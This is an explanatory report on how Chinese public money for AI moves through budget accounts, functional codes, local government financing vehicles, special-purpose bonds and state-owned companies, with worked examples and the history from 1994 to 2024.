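# Chinese state spending on AI outside the official budget: local financing vehicles, special bonds and state-owned companies

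## What China's published budgets show of technology spending

China's central and local governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) by giving research grants, equipping university laboratories, building data centers, buying stakes in companies and making loans. Some of this money passes through the main state budget, which has no line for AI. The rest moves through companies that local governments own, bonds that the finance ministry leaves out of its announced deficit, and state-owned enterprises that invest on their own account. Much of it appears in documents such as bond prospectuses and company annual reports, but there is no official total.

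Writers on Chinese public finance often call such spending "hidden", usually meaning that it is scattered or that officials recorded it under another name. The claim that officials deliberately concealed it is stronger and needs separate evidence.

Every March the Ministry of Finance submits a budget report to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The report gives last year's results and this year's plan for the central government and for all local governments combined (provinces, cities, counties and townships). "National" figures cover both. The ministry also releases monthly totals, and individual departments and cities publish their own budgets.

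### Four accounts and one deficit

China has four official budgets, and each has its own income. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) gives these national totals:

| Account | Main sources of money | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General public budget | Taxes, fees and ordinary government bonds | 28.74 trillion yuan |
| Government-managed funds | Land sales, other earmarked revenue and special bonds | 11.29 trillion yuan |
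| State capital operations | A share of state-owned enterprises' profits | 265 billion yuan |
| Social insurance funds | Insurance premiums and government subsidies | 11.14 trillion yuan |

The general public budget is about $4.2 trillion, at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. It pays for schools, hospitals, the army and most other ordinary government functions, including the official science and technology line. The second account, "government-managed funds," consists of earmarked revenue, mainly what local governments earn by selling the right to use state-owned land. Despite the similar name, these are different from government investment funds, which use state money to buy stakes in companies or in other funds.

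Governments often move money between the accounts. In 2025 they paid 2.91 trillion yuan in subsidies into the social insurance funds, so adding up the four accounts' totals counts that money twice. Enterprises paid 855 billion yuan of profit into the state capital account. Governments spent less than a third of this directly from the account and moved 574 billion yuan into the general public budget. They also topped up the general budget from the government-managed funds and reserves.

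The central government also transfers money to local governments, and this matters more for working out who pays for technology. In 2025 it transferred 10.19 trillion yuan through the general public budget, about 42 percent of what local governments spent under that budget. It also passed on most of the money it raised from ultra-long special treasury bonds, which are central government bonds, typically of 20 years or more, issued for named national purposes. Of the 1.3 trillion yuan raised, it spent 231 billion itself and sent 1.07 trillion to local governments. A project in a provincial city can therefore be funded by central government borrowing and still count as local spending.

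The headline deficit covers only the general public budget. For 2025 it was 5.66 trillion yuan, or 4.0 percent of GDP. Even for that account, it understates the gap between spending and revenue, because the ministry counts transfers from the other accounts, reserves and leftover money as income. These came to 1.58 trillion yuan. Without them, spending exceeded the year's revenue by 7.1 trillion yuan.

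The larger omission is in the government-managed funds. That account took in 5.77 trillion yuan of its own revenue in 2025 and spent nearly twice as much, and bonds covered the difference. Local governments raised 4.4 trillion yuan through special-purpose bonds, which are provincial government bonds tied to projects that are meant to earn enough to repay them. The central government issued its 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long bonds and borrowed another 500 billion to strengthen large state banks. This borrowing totals 6.2 trillion yuan, which is more than the headline deficit but is not counted in it.

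### Off-deficit and off-budget

Many writers call special-purpose bonds "off-budget". *China’s public sector deficit set to rise this year* (2025), a note from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes government-managed funds, state capital operations and social security funds as three off-budget items that the ministry reports. This usage is reasonable if "the budget" means the general public budget. But the same term is also used for borrowing that appears in no government account, so it does not distinguish money that can be traced in those accounts from money that cannot.

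Off-deficit spending appears in one of the four accounts but is not counted in the headline deficit. The main example is spending funded by special-purpose bonds. The legislature sets a ceiling on these bonds, the ministry reports how much local governments raised, and the money appears as spending in the government-managed funds. Off-budget spending appears in none of the four accounts. The main example is borrowing by a local government financing vehicle (LGFV), a company owned by a local government that borrows and invests on its behalf. If an LGFV takes out a bank loan to build a data center, the loan does not appear in any budget table.

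According to BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026), the headline deficit should stay at around 4 percent of GDP in 2026. The deficit across all four budget accounts is just over 8 percent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also includes LGFVs and government investment funds, puts the whole public sector's deficit at 14.2 percent. By these rough figures, about 4 points of GDP are off-deficit and about 6 more are off-budget. Six points is roughly 9 trillion yuan a year, several times the official science budget.

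The off-budget figure is much less certain because it depends on which companies are counted as arms of the government. For the end of 2023, the finance ministry put the hidden debt of local government financing vehicles at 14.3 trillion yuan, while the IMF, using a far broader definition, put it at 64.4 trillion. Officially, hidden debt is debt that a local government is expected to repay but that was raised outside its legal borrowing quota. Some of the companies in the IMF's count presumably earn enough to service their own loans, so treating all of that debt as public is a judgment. Under either definition, very little of the debt was for technology. Much of it was for roads, land and housing estates, so the totals show the scale of off-budget borrowing but not how much of it went to AI.

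### The official science and technology line

Within the general public budget, the central government spent 387.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, 7.1 percent more than in 2024. It budgeted 426.4 billion yuan for 2026, a rise of 10 percent. *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) gives the 2008 figure as about 107.7 billion yuan. The amount has roughly quadrupled since then, but its share of central spending has grown much less, from 8 percent to about 9.4 percent.

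For 2026, the ministry also reports 116.9 billion yuan for basic research, up 16.3 percent, and 156.9 billion for applied research, down about 13 percent (Chen, 2026, *China’s Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*). It attributes the increase to laboratory funding and central investment projects. It attributes the decrease to 2025 being the last year of a five-year plan, with some projects for the next plan not yet settled. The laboratories and projects behind these changes could include a great deal of AI research or hardly any.

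Governments at all levels spent 1,206.2 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, up 4.8 percent, according to the ministry's figures in Liu's report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*. Subtracting central spending leaves 818.5 billion yuan, or 68 percent of the total, for local governments. The growth rates imply that local spending rose by a little under 4 percent, half the central rate. From 2021 to 2025, combined central and local spending on science and technology totaled 5.4 trillion yuan, or 4 percent of all spending in the general public budget.

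The 68 percent local share measures who spent the money, so a central grant that a city spends counts as local. Local governments' own financial contribution to science is therefore smaller than 68 percent, but these figures do not show by how much. Who spends the money is still arguably the more useful measure for finding where AI money might be. More than two-thirds of the official budget line is in the books of thousands of provincial, city and county governments, and an analyst who reads only the central budget misses it.

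National budget spending on science and technology hardly grew in the first ten months of 2026. It fell by 1.8 percent in the first four months, to 290.1 billion yuan (Liu 2026, *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元*), partly because of timing. By the end of October it had reached 788.9 billion yuan, 0.5 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to a Finance Ministry release carried by CCTV News (*财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元*, 2026). These figures imply growth of about 2 percent from May to October.

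National science spending rose by only half a percent over the ten months, although the central government had budgeted a 10 percent increase in its own share. The monthly release does not split science spending between central and local governments, but if central spending had kept to its budgeted pace, local spending would have had to fall by about 4 percent. The actual local decline may have been smaller, since central research money tends to go out late in the year. Still, local governments had reason to economize, because their income from land sales fell by 25.8 percent over the same period.

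Meanwhile, AI investment was growing fast, and it raised budget revenue. Corporate income tax revenue rose by 5.9 percent in the same ten months. *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, attributes the increase to demand for AI computing and advanced storage and to fast-growing profits in electronics.

The flat science and technology line is not evidence that the Chinese state is leaving the AI boom to private companies. It would look just as flat if governments were spending heavily on AI through other parts of the budget, or through companies and bonds. The line is also not an upper limit on public AI spending. AI could have received at most 1.2 trillion yuan under the heading "science and technology" in 2025, but a system of codes determines which purchases go under that heading.

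### How officials code a payment

Before 2007, Chinese budgets sorted much of their spending by type of fund, such as capital construction or technical upgrading in enterprises. Readers could see that the state was building things, but not for what purpose. A reform that took effect in 2007 introduced the functional classification, an official code list that sorts spending by purpose. A separate economic classification sorts the same money by what it pays for directly, such as wages, office supplies, equipment or subsidies to companies. In principle, readers can combine the two to see, for example, that a given sum bought equipment for basic research.

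The functional list has three levels. A class has three digits, a section has five and an item has seven. Science and technology is class 206. Basic research is section 20602 within it, and "laboratories and related facilities" is item 2060204. The sections of class 206 are:

- 20601, administration
- 20602, basic research
- 20603, applied research
- 20604, technology research and development
- 20605, scientific facilities and services
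- 20606, social sciences
- 20607, popular science
- 20608, exchange and cooperation
- 20609, major science and technology projects
- 20699, other science and technology spending

Nearly every section also has its own "other" item, with a code that ends in 99. Any classification needs a catch-all, but the ones in this class can be large. Chen found that "other basic research" rose by 50.2 percent to 20.5 billion yuan in the 2026 central budget, faster than any of the named items she lists. The item can be even more prominent in a single institution's accounts. In those of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023), "other basic research" came to 715 million yuan. The next-largest basic research item, "special basic research", was 166 million, and all applied research came to about 8 million.

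The ministry reissues the code list each year, so a new code for AI would be most likely to appear in the 2026 budgets. Neither of the two city science budgets for 2026 discussed below has one, and the ministry's monthly spending figures have no line for AI. This is only weak evidence of concealment, because the list sorts spending by government function, and AI can serve any function. The United Nations' standard classification of government spending has no heading for AI either.

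In its review of fiscal policy in 2024, summarized by the news site Huanqiu, the ministry named AI among the fields toward which state-backed investment funds were steering private capital. It said the funds had drawn in more than 2 trillion yuan of outside money across all those fields. The March 2026 budget report lists "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines, among the future industries that the state will foster, but gives no sum for it.

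Chinese officials know that class 206 does not include all science spending. For the 2019 accounts, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Finance sent a survey form, *地方财政科学技术支出统计调查表*, to every province, prefecture and county. They asked for science spending under class 206 and, in a separate table, for science spending that local governments had recorded under other functions. An appendix matched class 206 codes to research and development, since the class includes some spending that is not research, such as science museums' public events. So the government has had the means to calculate a fuller figure for local science spending than the one in its monthly releases. The ministries did not ask about AI on the form.

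### One computing cluster, three buyers

Suppose a city spends 900 million yuan on a cluster of AI chips and divides it equally among a state laboratory, a public university and the city's data bureau, the office that runs its government data systems. The machines are identical and arrive in the same week. If the city pays from its general public budget, the codes could look like this:

| Recipient of 300 million yuan | Codes that officials could use | Line in the monthly national figures |
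|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2060204, laboratories and related facilities; 2060503, special funds for scientific facilities; 2060902, key research and development programs | Science and technology |
| University | 2050205, higher education; or 2060204, if the money comes as a laboratory grant | Education, or science and technology |
| Data bureau | Class 201, general public services; or class 215, which includes industry and information technology | None |

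Only the laboratory's share is sure to count as science spending. All the codes in the table are defensible. For example, an official who records a university's computers under higher education is following the rules.

The university's share would be very hard to spot. South China University of Technology, a large public university in Guangzhou, reported 5.3 billion yuan under the code for higher education and only about 50 million under the whole of class 206. The 5.3 billion covers all the university's running expenses, including salaries and buildings, so it doesn't measure research spending. A 300 million yuan cluster would make up less than 6 percent of it, and the code wouldn't distinguish the cluster from a dormitory. At the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which records large research sums under class 206, the same purchase might well have counted as science spending.

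The monthly figures do not show the data bureau's share separately. The ministry's October release lists ten main spending lines, from education to interest on debt, but not classes 201 or 215. The ten lines add up to 15.9 trillion of the 22.8 trillion yuan in the general public budget. The other 30 percent is included only in the total.

All of this assumes that the city pays cash from its main budget. It has other ways to get the same machines.

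A local government could issue a special-purpose bond to buy 900 million yuan of chips. The spending would then appear under government-managed funds, outside both the deficit and the science line. Its budget code would identify it only as bond-financed, so a reader would have to open the bond's project papers to learn that the money went to chips.

The city treasury could lend 900 million yuan to a company that buys the cluster. The city's accounts would then show no spending, because it has exchanged cash for another asset, a claim on the company. If a state bank makes the loan instead, the city's books show nothing unless the city helps pay the interest. In that case, the budget contains a subsidy of perhaps a few percent of the cluster's price.

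When the state buys equity in a company or pays into an investment fund, the budget records the payment once, as a capital injection, either in the general public budget or under state capital operations. It does not show what the recipient then buys. Recorded spending can also fall when the state gets money back from earlier investments. Central spending on state capital operations fell by 16.6 percent in 2025, mainly, according to the finance ministry, because the state had redeemed part of its capital in government investment funds and reduced recorded spending to match. Recorded spending could therefore be low even in a year of heavy new investment, if enough money came back from old investments.

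Or the city could have a company that it owns borrow the money, buy the cluster and rent out computing time. This off-budget route makes the most difference, because the purchase appears in none of the four accounts and only the rent does. If the laboratory, the university and the data bureau together pay the company 100 million yuan in the first year, the budget shows that amount spread over three classes, probably as a purchase of services. Even if an analyst found every payment, they would add up to only a ninth of the investment.

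The differences have ordinary causes. A city short of tax revenue has good reason to prefer a loan or a company purchase to a cash payment, whether or not anyone is checking its spending.

### How much detail two cities publish

Shanghai and Shenzhen are among China's richest cities and its most active in AI. Their science departments both publish budgets down to the seven-digit item, which is about the best disclosure local governments offer.

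The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau budgeted 9.92 billion yuan for 2026, up 12.2 percent. More than half, 5.31 billion, is under a single item, laboratories and related facilities, and another 2.59 billion is under key research and development programs. The bureau also divides its project money into 11 named programs and describes each in about a paragraph. In that list, the 5.31 billion appears as a program for "platforms", which covers national, provincial and city laboratories, basic research institutes, a quantum science center, and sites where companies can test and scale up new products.

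The bureau's goals for the year include a campaign to build a domestic ecosystem for AI computing, along with campaigns for AI agents that run on devices and for open-source operating systems and chip designs. None of the 11 programs is named after the AI computing campaign, and the document lists no amount for it. The money could come from the platform program, from the 2.84 billion yuan program for applied research, whose description mentions bottleneck technologies, or from a different department.

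The economic classification does not show how much of the money buys equipment such as computing clusters, because the bureau hands out the money and the recipients do the buying. The bureau enters 9.84 billion yuan, 99 percent of its budget, as "other subsidies to enterprises". Its own planned capital spending is 299,000 yuan, most of it for a car, and its procurement plan comes to 6.2 million yuan, all for services. A reader looking for chip purchases would have to check the recipients' own budgets and tenders. According to a note in the document, secret projects are left out, as the rules require.

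Shanghai publishes less detail. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市2026年市级单位预算* totals 5.05 billion yuan. The largest items are high-technology research at 1.66 billion, "special technical foundations" at 1.25 billion and special basic research at 1.05 billion. The section on the commission's functions and internal structure contains only the word "omitted". Three projects with performance targets account for 4.96 billion yuan, or 98 percent of the budget, but the document does not name them.

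The two budgets are also hard to compare with each other. Shenzhen's bureau puts more than half of its money under laboratories and related facilities, and Shanghai's commission puts nothing there. Another Shanghai body may pay for the city's laboratories, or the commission may pay for them and file the money under technical foundations or basic research. An analyst who compared the cities by the laboratory code would get 5.31 billion yuan for Shenzhen and zero for Shanghai, but the difference would mostly reflect how they file their spending, not how much they spend on laboratories.

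Shanghai's commission also applies the economic classification only to its running costs. Its published budget sets aside 70,000 yuan each for printing and electricity, but does not break down the 4.98 billion yuan of project money into equipment, salaries and grants.

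## 1994 to 2014: local governments learn to borrow through companies

In the 1990s, Chinese local governments began using city-owned companies to borrow money and build roads and sewers. Their cities were growing, but the governments had little tax revenue and no legal right to borrow.

### Why construction left the budget

Under central planning, the Chinese state relied largely on the monopoly profits of its own enterprises for revenue. Market reforms eroded those profits, and government revenue fell from more than 30 percent of GDP in 1978 to 10 percent in 1995–96, according to Wong's *From growth engine to fiscal drag*. By Wong's figures, the decline was well under way before the tax reform of 1994, where many accounts of local debt begin. The state moved most capital spending out of the budget and left local governments to find their own money for urban growth.

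Before the 1994 reform, local governments collected and spent almost 80 percent of all taxes and paid Beijing a contracted sum. Afterward their share fell to 50 percent and then to 40 (Bai, Hsieh and Song 2016, *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion*), but they kept most of their spending duties. They still account for about 85 percent of budget spending but earn only 55 percent of revenue, and central transfers fill the gap. These transfers gave richer localities little freedom after the reform, because Beijing earmarked more than 80 percent of the money for particular purposes, especially social security and welfare.

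The 1994 Budget Law prohibited local governments from running deficits, so they could not legally borrow the difference. In the late 1990s Beijing also took over the appointment of local bank officers, so local party officials lost much of their power to steer loans to favored projects.

Companies, however, could sign loan contracts that cities could not. Before 2009 the central government limited this exception to companies that built roads and bridges and to urban development investment companies. Only 17 of these local government financing vehicles issued bonds in 2006. Bai and colleagues estimate that implicit local debt in 2008 was less than 6 trillion yuan, about 20 percent of GDP.

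### How a financing vehicle works

The city starts by founding a company. The company is a separate legal entity (Xu, Yang and Wei 2011, in the newspaper *China Trade News*), so the debts are in its name and not the city's.

Next, the city gives the company assets to borrow against, usually land, because local governments control the right to use it and its value was rising. Some cities used much weaker assets, such as public roads, which enlarge a company's balance sheet but do little to help a bank recover its loan. The National Audit Office's *全国政府性债务审计结果* (2013), a nationwide audit of government debt, identified 71 vehicles that had improperly received roads, parks and reserve land as capital, worth 54.5 billion yuan in all.

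The company then borrows from banks, issues bonds, or turns to trust companies, which pool investors' money and lend it. When regulators reviewed bank loans to vehicles in mid-2010, they found that only 27 percent had gone to projects with enough income to repay them. Banks had made the other loans expecting somebody else to repay them if necessary.

Lenders assume that the city will rescue its company. This expectation, called the implicit guarantee, has little legal basis. Under an official guide to resolving local debt, *地方政府性债务风险分类处置指南*, a city that signed an invalid guarantee owes at most half of what the borrower cannot repay. If the city gave no guarantee, it may choose to help, but it can then claim the money back from the company.

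In practice, governments did repay some of this debt. The audit office calculated that, since 2007, public money had covered at most 19 percent of any year's principal repayments on debt that governments had guaranteed, and at most 15 percent on debt that they had no legal duty to repay. Most repayments came from other sources, including new loans, so these figures understate how much the borrowers depended on their lenders' confidence in the city.

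The city can help the company repay its debt by selling land and passing on the proceeds, paying a yearly subsidy, or contracting to buy what the company builds. In a variant called build-transfer, a construction company finances and builds a project, and the government buys it afterward, often in installments. Land sales were the most important source of support. At the end of 2012, local governments had promised to repay 3.5 trillion yuan of debt from land sales, 37 percent of the debt they were directly obliged to repay.

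### A technology park for 1 billion yuan

Suppose a city wants a technology park that costs 1 billion yuan: 300 million for land and 700 million for buildings and equipment. It founds a park company and gives it the land and 100 million yuan in cash. The company borrows the remaining 600 million for five years at 6 percent. Once the park opens, tenants pay 20 million yuan a year in rent. Running costs are 10 million and interest is 36 million, so the city pays a subsidy of 26 million a year. Leaving depreciation aside, the two sets of books look like this:

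| Event | City's budget | Company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds the park | 100 million yuan, as a capital injection | Assets of 1 billion, debt of 600 million, equity of 400 million |
| The park operates, each year for five years | 26 million, as a subsidy | Rent and subsidy of 46 million; running costs and interest of 46 million |
| The debt falls due and the city sells nearby land to repay it | 600 million of land revenue and 600 million of spending | No debt, equity of 1 billion |
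| Or: the debt falls due and the company takes out a new loan | Nothing | Debt still 600 million |

Before the debt falls due, only 230 million yuan has passed through the city's budget for a park that cost 1 billion yuan. The loan has not increased the city's deficit or its legal debt. Neither budget entry has to be classified as science and technology spending.

If the city repays the loan by selling land, the other 600 million enters the budget five years late, in the government-managed funds, where it might look like ordinary urban construction. If the company keeps refinancing the loan, the 600 million never enters the budget.

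The company's accounts are much more useful because they show the debt, the subsidy and the full cost of the park. But they may not break the 700 million of buildings and equipment down into laboratories, offices and computers, and a company that has issued no bonds may not publish its accounts.

### The stimulus makes the exception normal

In November 2008, during the global financial crisis, China announced a stimulus program of 4 trillion yuan, about 11 percent of annual GDP, to be spent by the end of 2010. The central government let local governments set up financing vehicles to fund much of it.

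Bai and colleagues estimated how much of the stimulus went through the budget. They assumed that, without it, spending in the relevant categories would have stayed constant as a share of GDP, and counted anything above that as stimulus. They found 1.07 trillion yuan of extra spending in the published budgets, about a quarter of the total, and 2.81 trillion outside them. The official deficit rose only slightly, from an average of 1.4 percent of GDP in 2000–08 to 2 percent in 2009 and 2010.

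About nine-tenths of the spending outside the budget went to transport, water and power networks. The program also included a 370 billion yuan category for innovation and industrial restructuring. Bai and colleagues matched the other six categories to headings in the published budgets, but their table has no match for this one. Technology spending was already hard to trace, even when the government had announced the amount in advance.

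*The Financing of Local Government in China* (Chen, He and Liu, 2017) found that local governments replaced some of the bank loans of 2009 with other kinds of debt as the loans came due. Much of the new money came from shadow banking, or lending outside the ordinary banking system.

### Two national audits

China had no official total for local government debt until June 2011, when the National Audit Office put it at 10.7 trillion yuan, more than a quarter of GDP (Wang Xiaotian, 2011, *Local govts' overall debts hit $1.65 trillion*). The auditors counted 6,576 local financing vehicles, and about 80 percent of the debt was bank loans, according to Institutional Investor.

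Auditors also found irregularities in 530.9 billion yuan of the debt, about 5 percent (Wei 2012, *Audit finds 'questionable' local govt transactions*). These included loans with improper collateral and 35.1 billion yuan that borrowers had diverted into shares, property and polluting factories.

The second audit, in August and September 2013, was larger. The audit office sent out 54,400 auditors, who checked nearly 2.5 million debts on 730,000 projects.

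| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the debt figures | End of 2010 | End of June 2013 |
| Local governments covered | Provinces, cities, counties | Provinces, cities, counties, townships |
| Vehicles | 6,576 | 7,170 |
| Local debt, including guarantees and possible rescues | 10.7 trillion yuan | 17.9 trillion yuan |
| Part owed by vehicles | 4.97 trillion yuan | 6.97 trillion yuan |
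| Bank loans as a share of local debt | About 80 percent | 57 percent |

China Daily (2013) reported that total debt rose 67 percent, but part of the increase came from the second audit's wider coverage. That audit added townships, which owed about 365 billion yuan, and nearly 2 trillion yuan of debt from types of borrower and contract that the first audit had left out. Without these additions, debt rose roughly 45 percent in two and a half years.

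The 17.9 trillion yuan total combines three kinds of debt. Local governments were directly responsible for 10.9 trillion, had guaranteed another 2.7 trillion, and might have to help with 4.3 trillion more. The auditors warned against adding the three together because the borrowers were supposed to repay the last two kinds themselves.

Build-transfer debt totaled about 1.5 trillion yuan in the published figures, at most a fifth of the increase. That doesn't support the earlier claim in Chinascope's *State Audit*, which summarized a Chinese press report before the results came out and attributed the growth largely to build-transfer contracts.

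Financing vehicles owed 39 percent of the audited debt. Government departments and public institutions owed much of the rest, and other state-owned companies owed 3.1 trillion yuan. Counting only companies labeled as financing vehicles can therefore miss a lot of local government borrowing.

Most of the money went to roads, housing and utilities. Of the borrowed money that local governments had already spent and were directly obliged to repay, 87 percent had gone to infrastructure and public services. Across all three kinds of debt, about 35 percent had gone to municipal works such as subways, water and gas, 24 percent to transport, 11 percent to buying land and 7 percent to subsidized housing. Education, science, culture and health together received 6 percent, and the audit gave no separate figure for science.

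Bai and colleagues describe a different pattern in later spending. They estimate that local governments spent about 11 percent of GDP off balance sheet in 2014 and 2015, with 8.6 points going to essentially commercial projects and 2.4 to infrastructure. The two findings are compatible because the audit covered debt built up by mid-2013, while the estimate covers new spending after that. If the estimate is right, financing vehicles were already moving into business investment well before AI became a priority.

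For technology, the importance of all this is the accounting route, which works as well for a data center as for a bridge.

### The 2014 reform

The State Council, China's cabinet, had already ordered a cleanup of the vehicles in 2010. After the first audit, the audit office said vehicles would be barred from taking on new debt, according to Reuters' *China audits local government finances in debt clean-up* (2011). In 2013 the auditors still found 533 vehicles raising money in breach of the 2010 order.

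In 2014 the government combined a prohibition with a legal alternative. The revised Budget Law, which took effect in 2015, gave local governments the right to borrow within limits. The State Council's *Strengthening the Administration of Local Government Debts* (2014), usually called Document 43, set out the rules:

- Only provincial-level governments may issue bonds. Cities and counties borrow through their province.
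- General bonds pay for projects without income, and governments repay them from the general public budget. Special bonds pay for projects with some income.
- The national legislature approves the total, and the finance ministry divides it among the regions.
- Governments may not borrow through companies, and vehicles may not add to government debt.
- The central government will not bail out local governments.

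Wong describes this as opening the front door and closing the back door. From 2015 to 2018, local governments also swapped much of the vehicles' old debt for official bonds.

Li Jingwei, an economist at Fudan University, predicted in November 2014 that the vehicles would survive. In *地方融资平台转型需分类推进*, he noted that the national quota for local government bonds that year was 400 billion yuan, a small fraction of what the vehicles had borrowed. He expected quotas to stay small. He calculated that even by American standards, China's local governments would issue only 850 billion to 1.7 trillion yuan a year.

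He was wrong about the quotas, which reached 4.47 trillion yuan in 2021, but right about the vehicles. Local governments invested about 12.2 trillion yuan in infrastructure that year, by Wong's estimate, so bonds could cover little more than a third of it. Land sales, other public money and private partners were supposed to supply the rest. When they fell short, local governments turned to their vehicles again. Beijing added to the pressure by using infrastructure to stimulate the economy and assigning most of the work to local governments. Vehicle debt was 40 trillion yuan in 2019 and 66 trillion in 2024, according to IMF estimates that Wong cites.

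The rules also left room for this borrowing. Under Document 43, banks had to keep lending to projects already under way if the projects met state regulations. A financing vehicle was also still a company and could borrow for its own business. Whether a new industrial park counts as the company's business or the city's often depends on how it is labeled.

Lenders also had little reason to stop expecting a rescue. When the risk of defaults rose in 2022 and 2023, the central government arranged refinancing and, according to Wong, gave a blanket guarantee on vehicle debt maturing through 2025. Vehicles issued about $580 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2025, according to BOFIT's *Local government borrowing drives growth in China’s aggregate financing* (2025). About 80 percent of that money refinanced or repaid older debt, leaving at most about a fifth for new projects.

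### Two ways to count the debt

The finance ministry's hidden-debt figure is far below the IMF's estimate because the ministry uses a legal test, counting only debt for public projects that local governments explicitly backed. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) uses an economic test, which treats a company that does the government's work as part of the government. It adds the debt of local financing vehicles and government investment funds to the official debt and calls the total "augmented debt", which was 117 percent of GDP in 2024 and an estimated 126.6 percent in 2025.

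The difference between the IMF's total and the official debt is what the IMF adds for financing vehicles and funds. The ministry's figures here come from Caixin's *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years* (2026).

| End of year | Official hidden debt | IMF's addition for vehicles and funds |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14.3 trillion yuan | About 73 trillion yuan |
| 2024 | 10.5 trillion yuan | About 76 trillion yuan |
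| 2025 | 6.5 trillion yuan | About 82 trillion yuan (estimate) |

Hidden debt fell because local governments replaced it with official bonds and because officials reclassified many vehicles as ordinary companies. The bond swaps should also have reduced the IMF's addition, since they moved debt from the vehicles to the governments. The addition rose instead, which suggests that vehicles and funds together took on more new debt than the swaps removed.

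The IMF has used the same list of vehicles since 2020, so reclassification does not change which ones it counts. It takes their debts from company accounts in Wind, a Chinese financial database. Beijing has barred most foreign analysts from Wind's statistics since May 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends*, so few outsiders can check the calculation. The IMF also describes the size of the gap imprecisely, putting vehicle debt at about four times the official hidden debt in its report's main text and at more than three times in an appendix.

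China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, gave a third figure, which lies between the two. He put the vehicles' "operational" debt to financial institutions at 14.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. According to Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *As China’s Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges*, this debt is outside the official hidden-debt category, but local governments still bear some responsibility for repaying it. A debt researcher they interviewed divides it into debt backed by no asset, debt backed by an asset that earns nothing, and debt backed by an asset that earns money, which is the only kind that resembles ordinary company debt.

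The government plans to clear all hidden debt and remove every vehicle from its official list by the end of June 2027. The list began with about 18,000 companies and had shrunk by 71 percent by September 2025. The IMF warns that companies may get less scrutiny after they leave the list, even if they still do the government's work. The technology park company from the example could leave once it had cleared its hidden debt, stopped borrowing for the city and obtained its main creditors' agreement. The city would still own the company, which could borrow as an ordinary business for the park's next building.

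## 2015 to 2024: special-purpose bonds and the project papers behind them

Under the 2014 reform, special-purpose bonds were to replace the financing vehicles' borrowing for projects that earn some income. The annual quota for new special bonds grew from 1.35 trillion yuan in 2018 to 3.65 trillion in 2021, when it made up about four-fifths of all the new bonds Beijing allowed local governments to issue.

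Special-purpose bonds are not counted in the official deficit, but they are much easier to follow than a financing vehicle's loans because local governments publish papers on each project. The papers for a data center can list individual types of server. However, the papers are forecasts that officials and companies write to get money, and auditors have found cases where the forecasts were inflated or the money was used for something else.

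### From the national quota to a city's company

The finance ministry divides the year's national quota among the provinces, and each province then divides its share among its cities and counties. Every locality also has a ceiling on its total official debt. Baoshan, a city in Yunnan province, owed 45.0 billion yuan under a ceiling of 47.2 billion, according to an implementation plan that its Longyang district published in March 2024. That left the city room to borrow about 2 billion more.

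Local departments and city-owned companies propose the projects. The local development and reform office, which handles economic planning, approves each project's feasibility study. Its national counterpart and the finance ministry then screen the proposals, and the province chooses projects for its next bond from those that pass.

The province sells the bond, often for several unrelated projects. In October 2024 Shanghai, which has the rank of a province, offered a 30-year special bond for 136 million yuan. The disclosure form lists five projects: a mental hospital, a cultural venue, a sports and arts center, pipes for industrial wastewater, and repairs to storm drains and sewers.

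Outside such cities, the province lends the money on to the city or county, whose finance bureau pays the project company in installments as construction advances. The spending appears in the government-managed funds account, where bonds are now the main source of money for some cities. In 2022 Baoshan received 3.9 billion yuan from special bonds and 3.0 billion from land sales and other fund revenue, down from 10 billion in fund revenue in 2020.

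The company repays the bond by sending its project income to the local finance bureau, which passes it to the province, and the province pays the investors. If the company does not pay, the finance bureau can deduct the money from related budget funds. Investors therefore rely on the province's credit and have little reason to check whether a data center has customers.

### The rule that income must cover repayment

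A special bond may fund only a public-interest project, and planners use a coverage ratio to test whether the project's income would repay the debt:

**coverage ratio = (income − operating costs − taxes) ÷ (principal + interest)**

Each term is a total over the life of the debt. A ratio of 1 means the project earns just enough to repay what it borrowed.

Longyang district planned a digital infrastructure project using 390 million yuan of 20-year bonds. It forecast 961.8 million yuan of income, 78.5 million of operating costs and 31.6 million of taxes, leaving 851.7 million for repayment. At the assumed interest rate of 4.8 percent, principal and interest total 764.4 million, so the forecast funds would cover repayment 1.11 times.

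The test is weaker than it looks because it compares a project's income with its debt, not its cost. Shanghai's storm drain and sewer repairs cost 224.5 million yuan, of which only 20 million comes from bonds. The forecast income of 45.7 million yuan covers the bond payments 1.24 times, so the project passes even though that income would recover only a fifth of its cost.

A project's income can also be public money. Both sewage projects get all their income from a share of the district's land sale revenue, and the hospital's income includes government subsidies. A special bond can therefore depend on the land market, as the financing vehicles' debt does.

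### The papers that local governments publish

| Paper | Who prepares it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | The project company and local departments | Site, design, budget, sources of money, forecast income and costs |
| Accountant's assessment | An accounting firm | A check of the forecast and the coverage ratio |
| Legal opinion | A law firm | Who owns the company, whether it may use the money, and which approvals the project has |
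| Credit rating | A rating agency | One grade for the whole bond |
| Disclosure form | The issuing government | Project types, amounts, yearly income and coverage ratios |
| Notice of change | The local finance bureau | New uses, costs or financing, often with revised versions of the other papers |

The implementation plan, which often runs to dozens of pages, is by far the most useful document for someone looking for spending on computers. The disclosure form is easier to search but much less detailed. Shanghai's form is a standard template with boxes for types such as land reserves, railways, nursing homes and cold storage, but none for AI or computing. A data center would probably go under "new infrastructure", which is divided into information, integrated and innovation infrastructure. A 5G network could go under the same heading.

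The rating adds almost nothing about a project. Shanghai's bond has the top grade, AAA, and all five projects share it.

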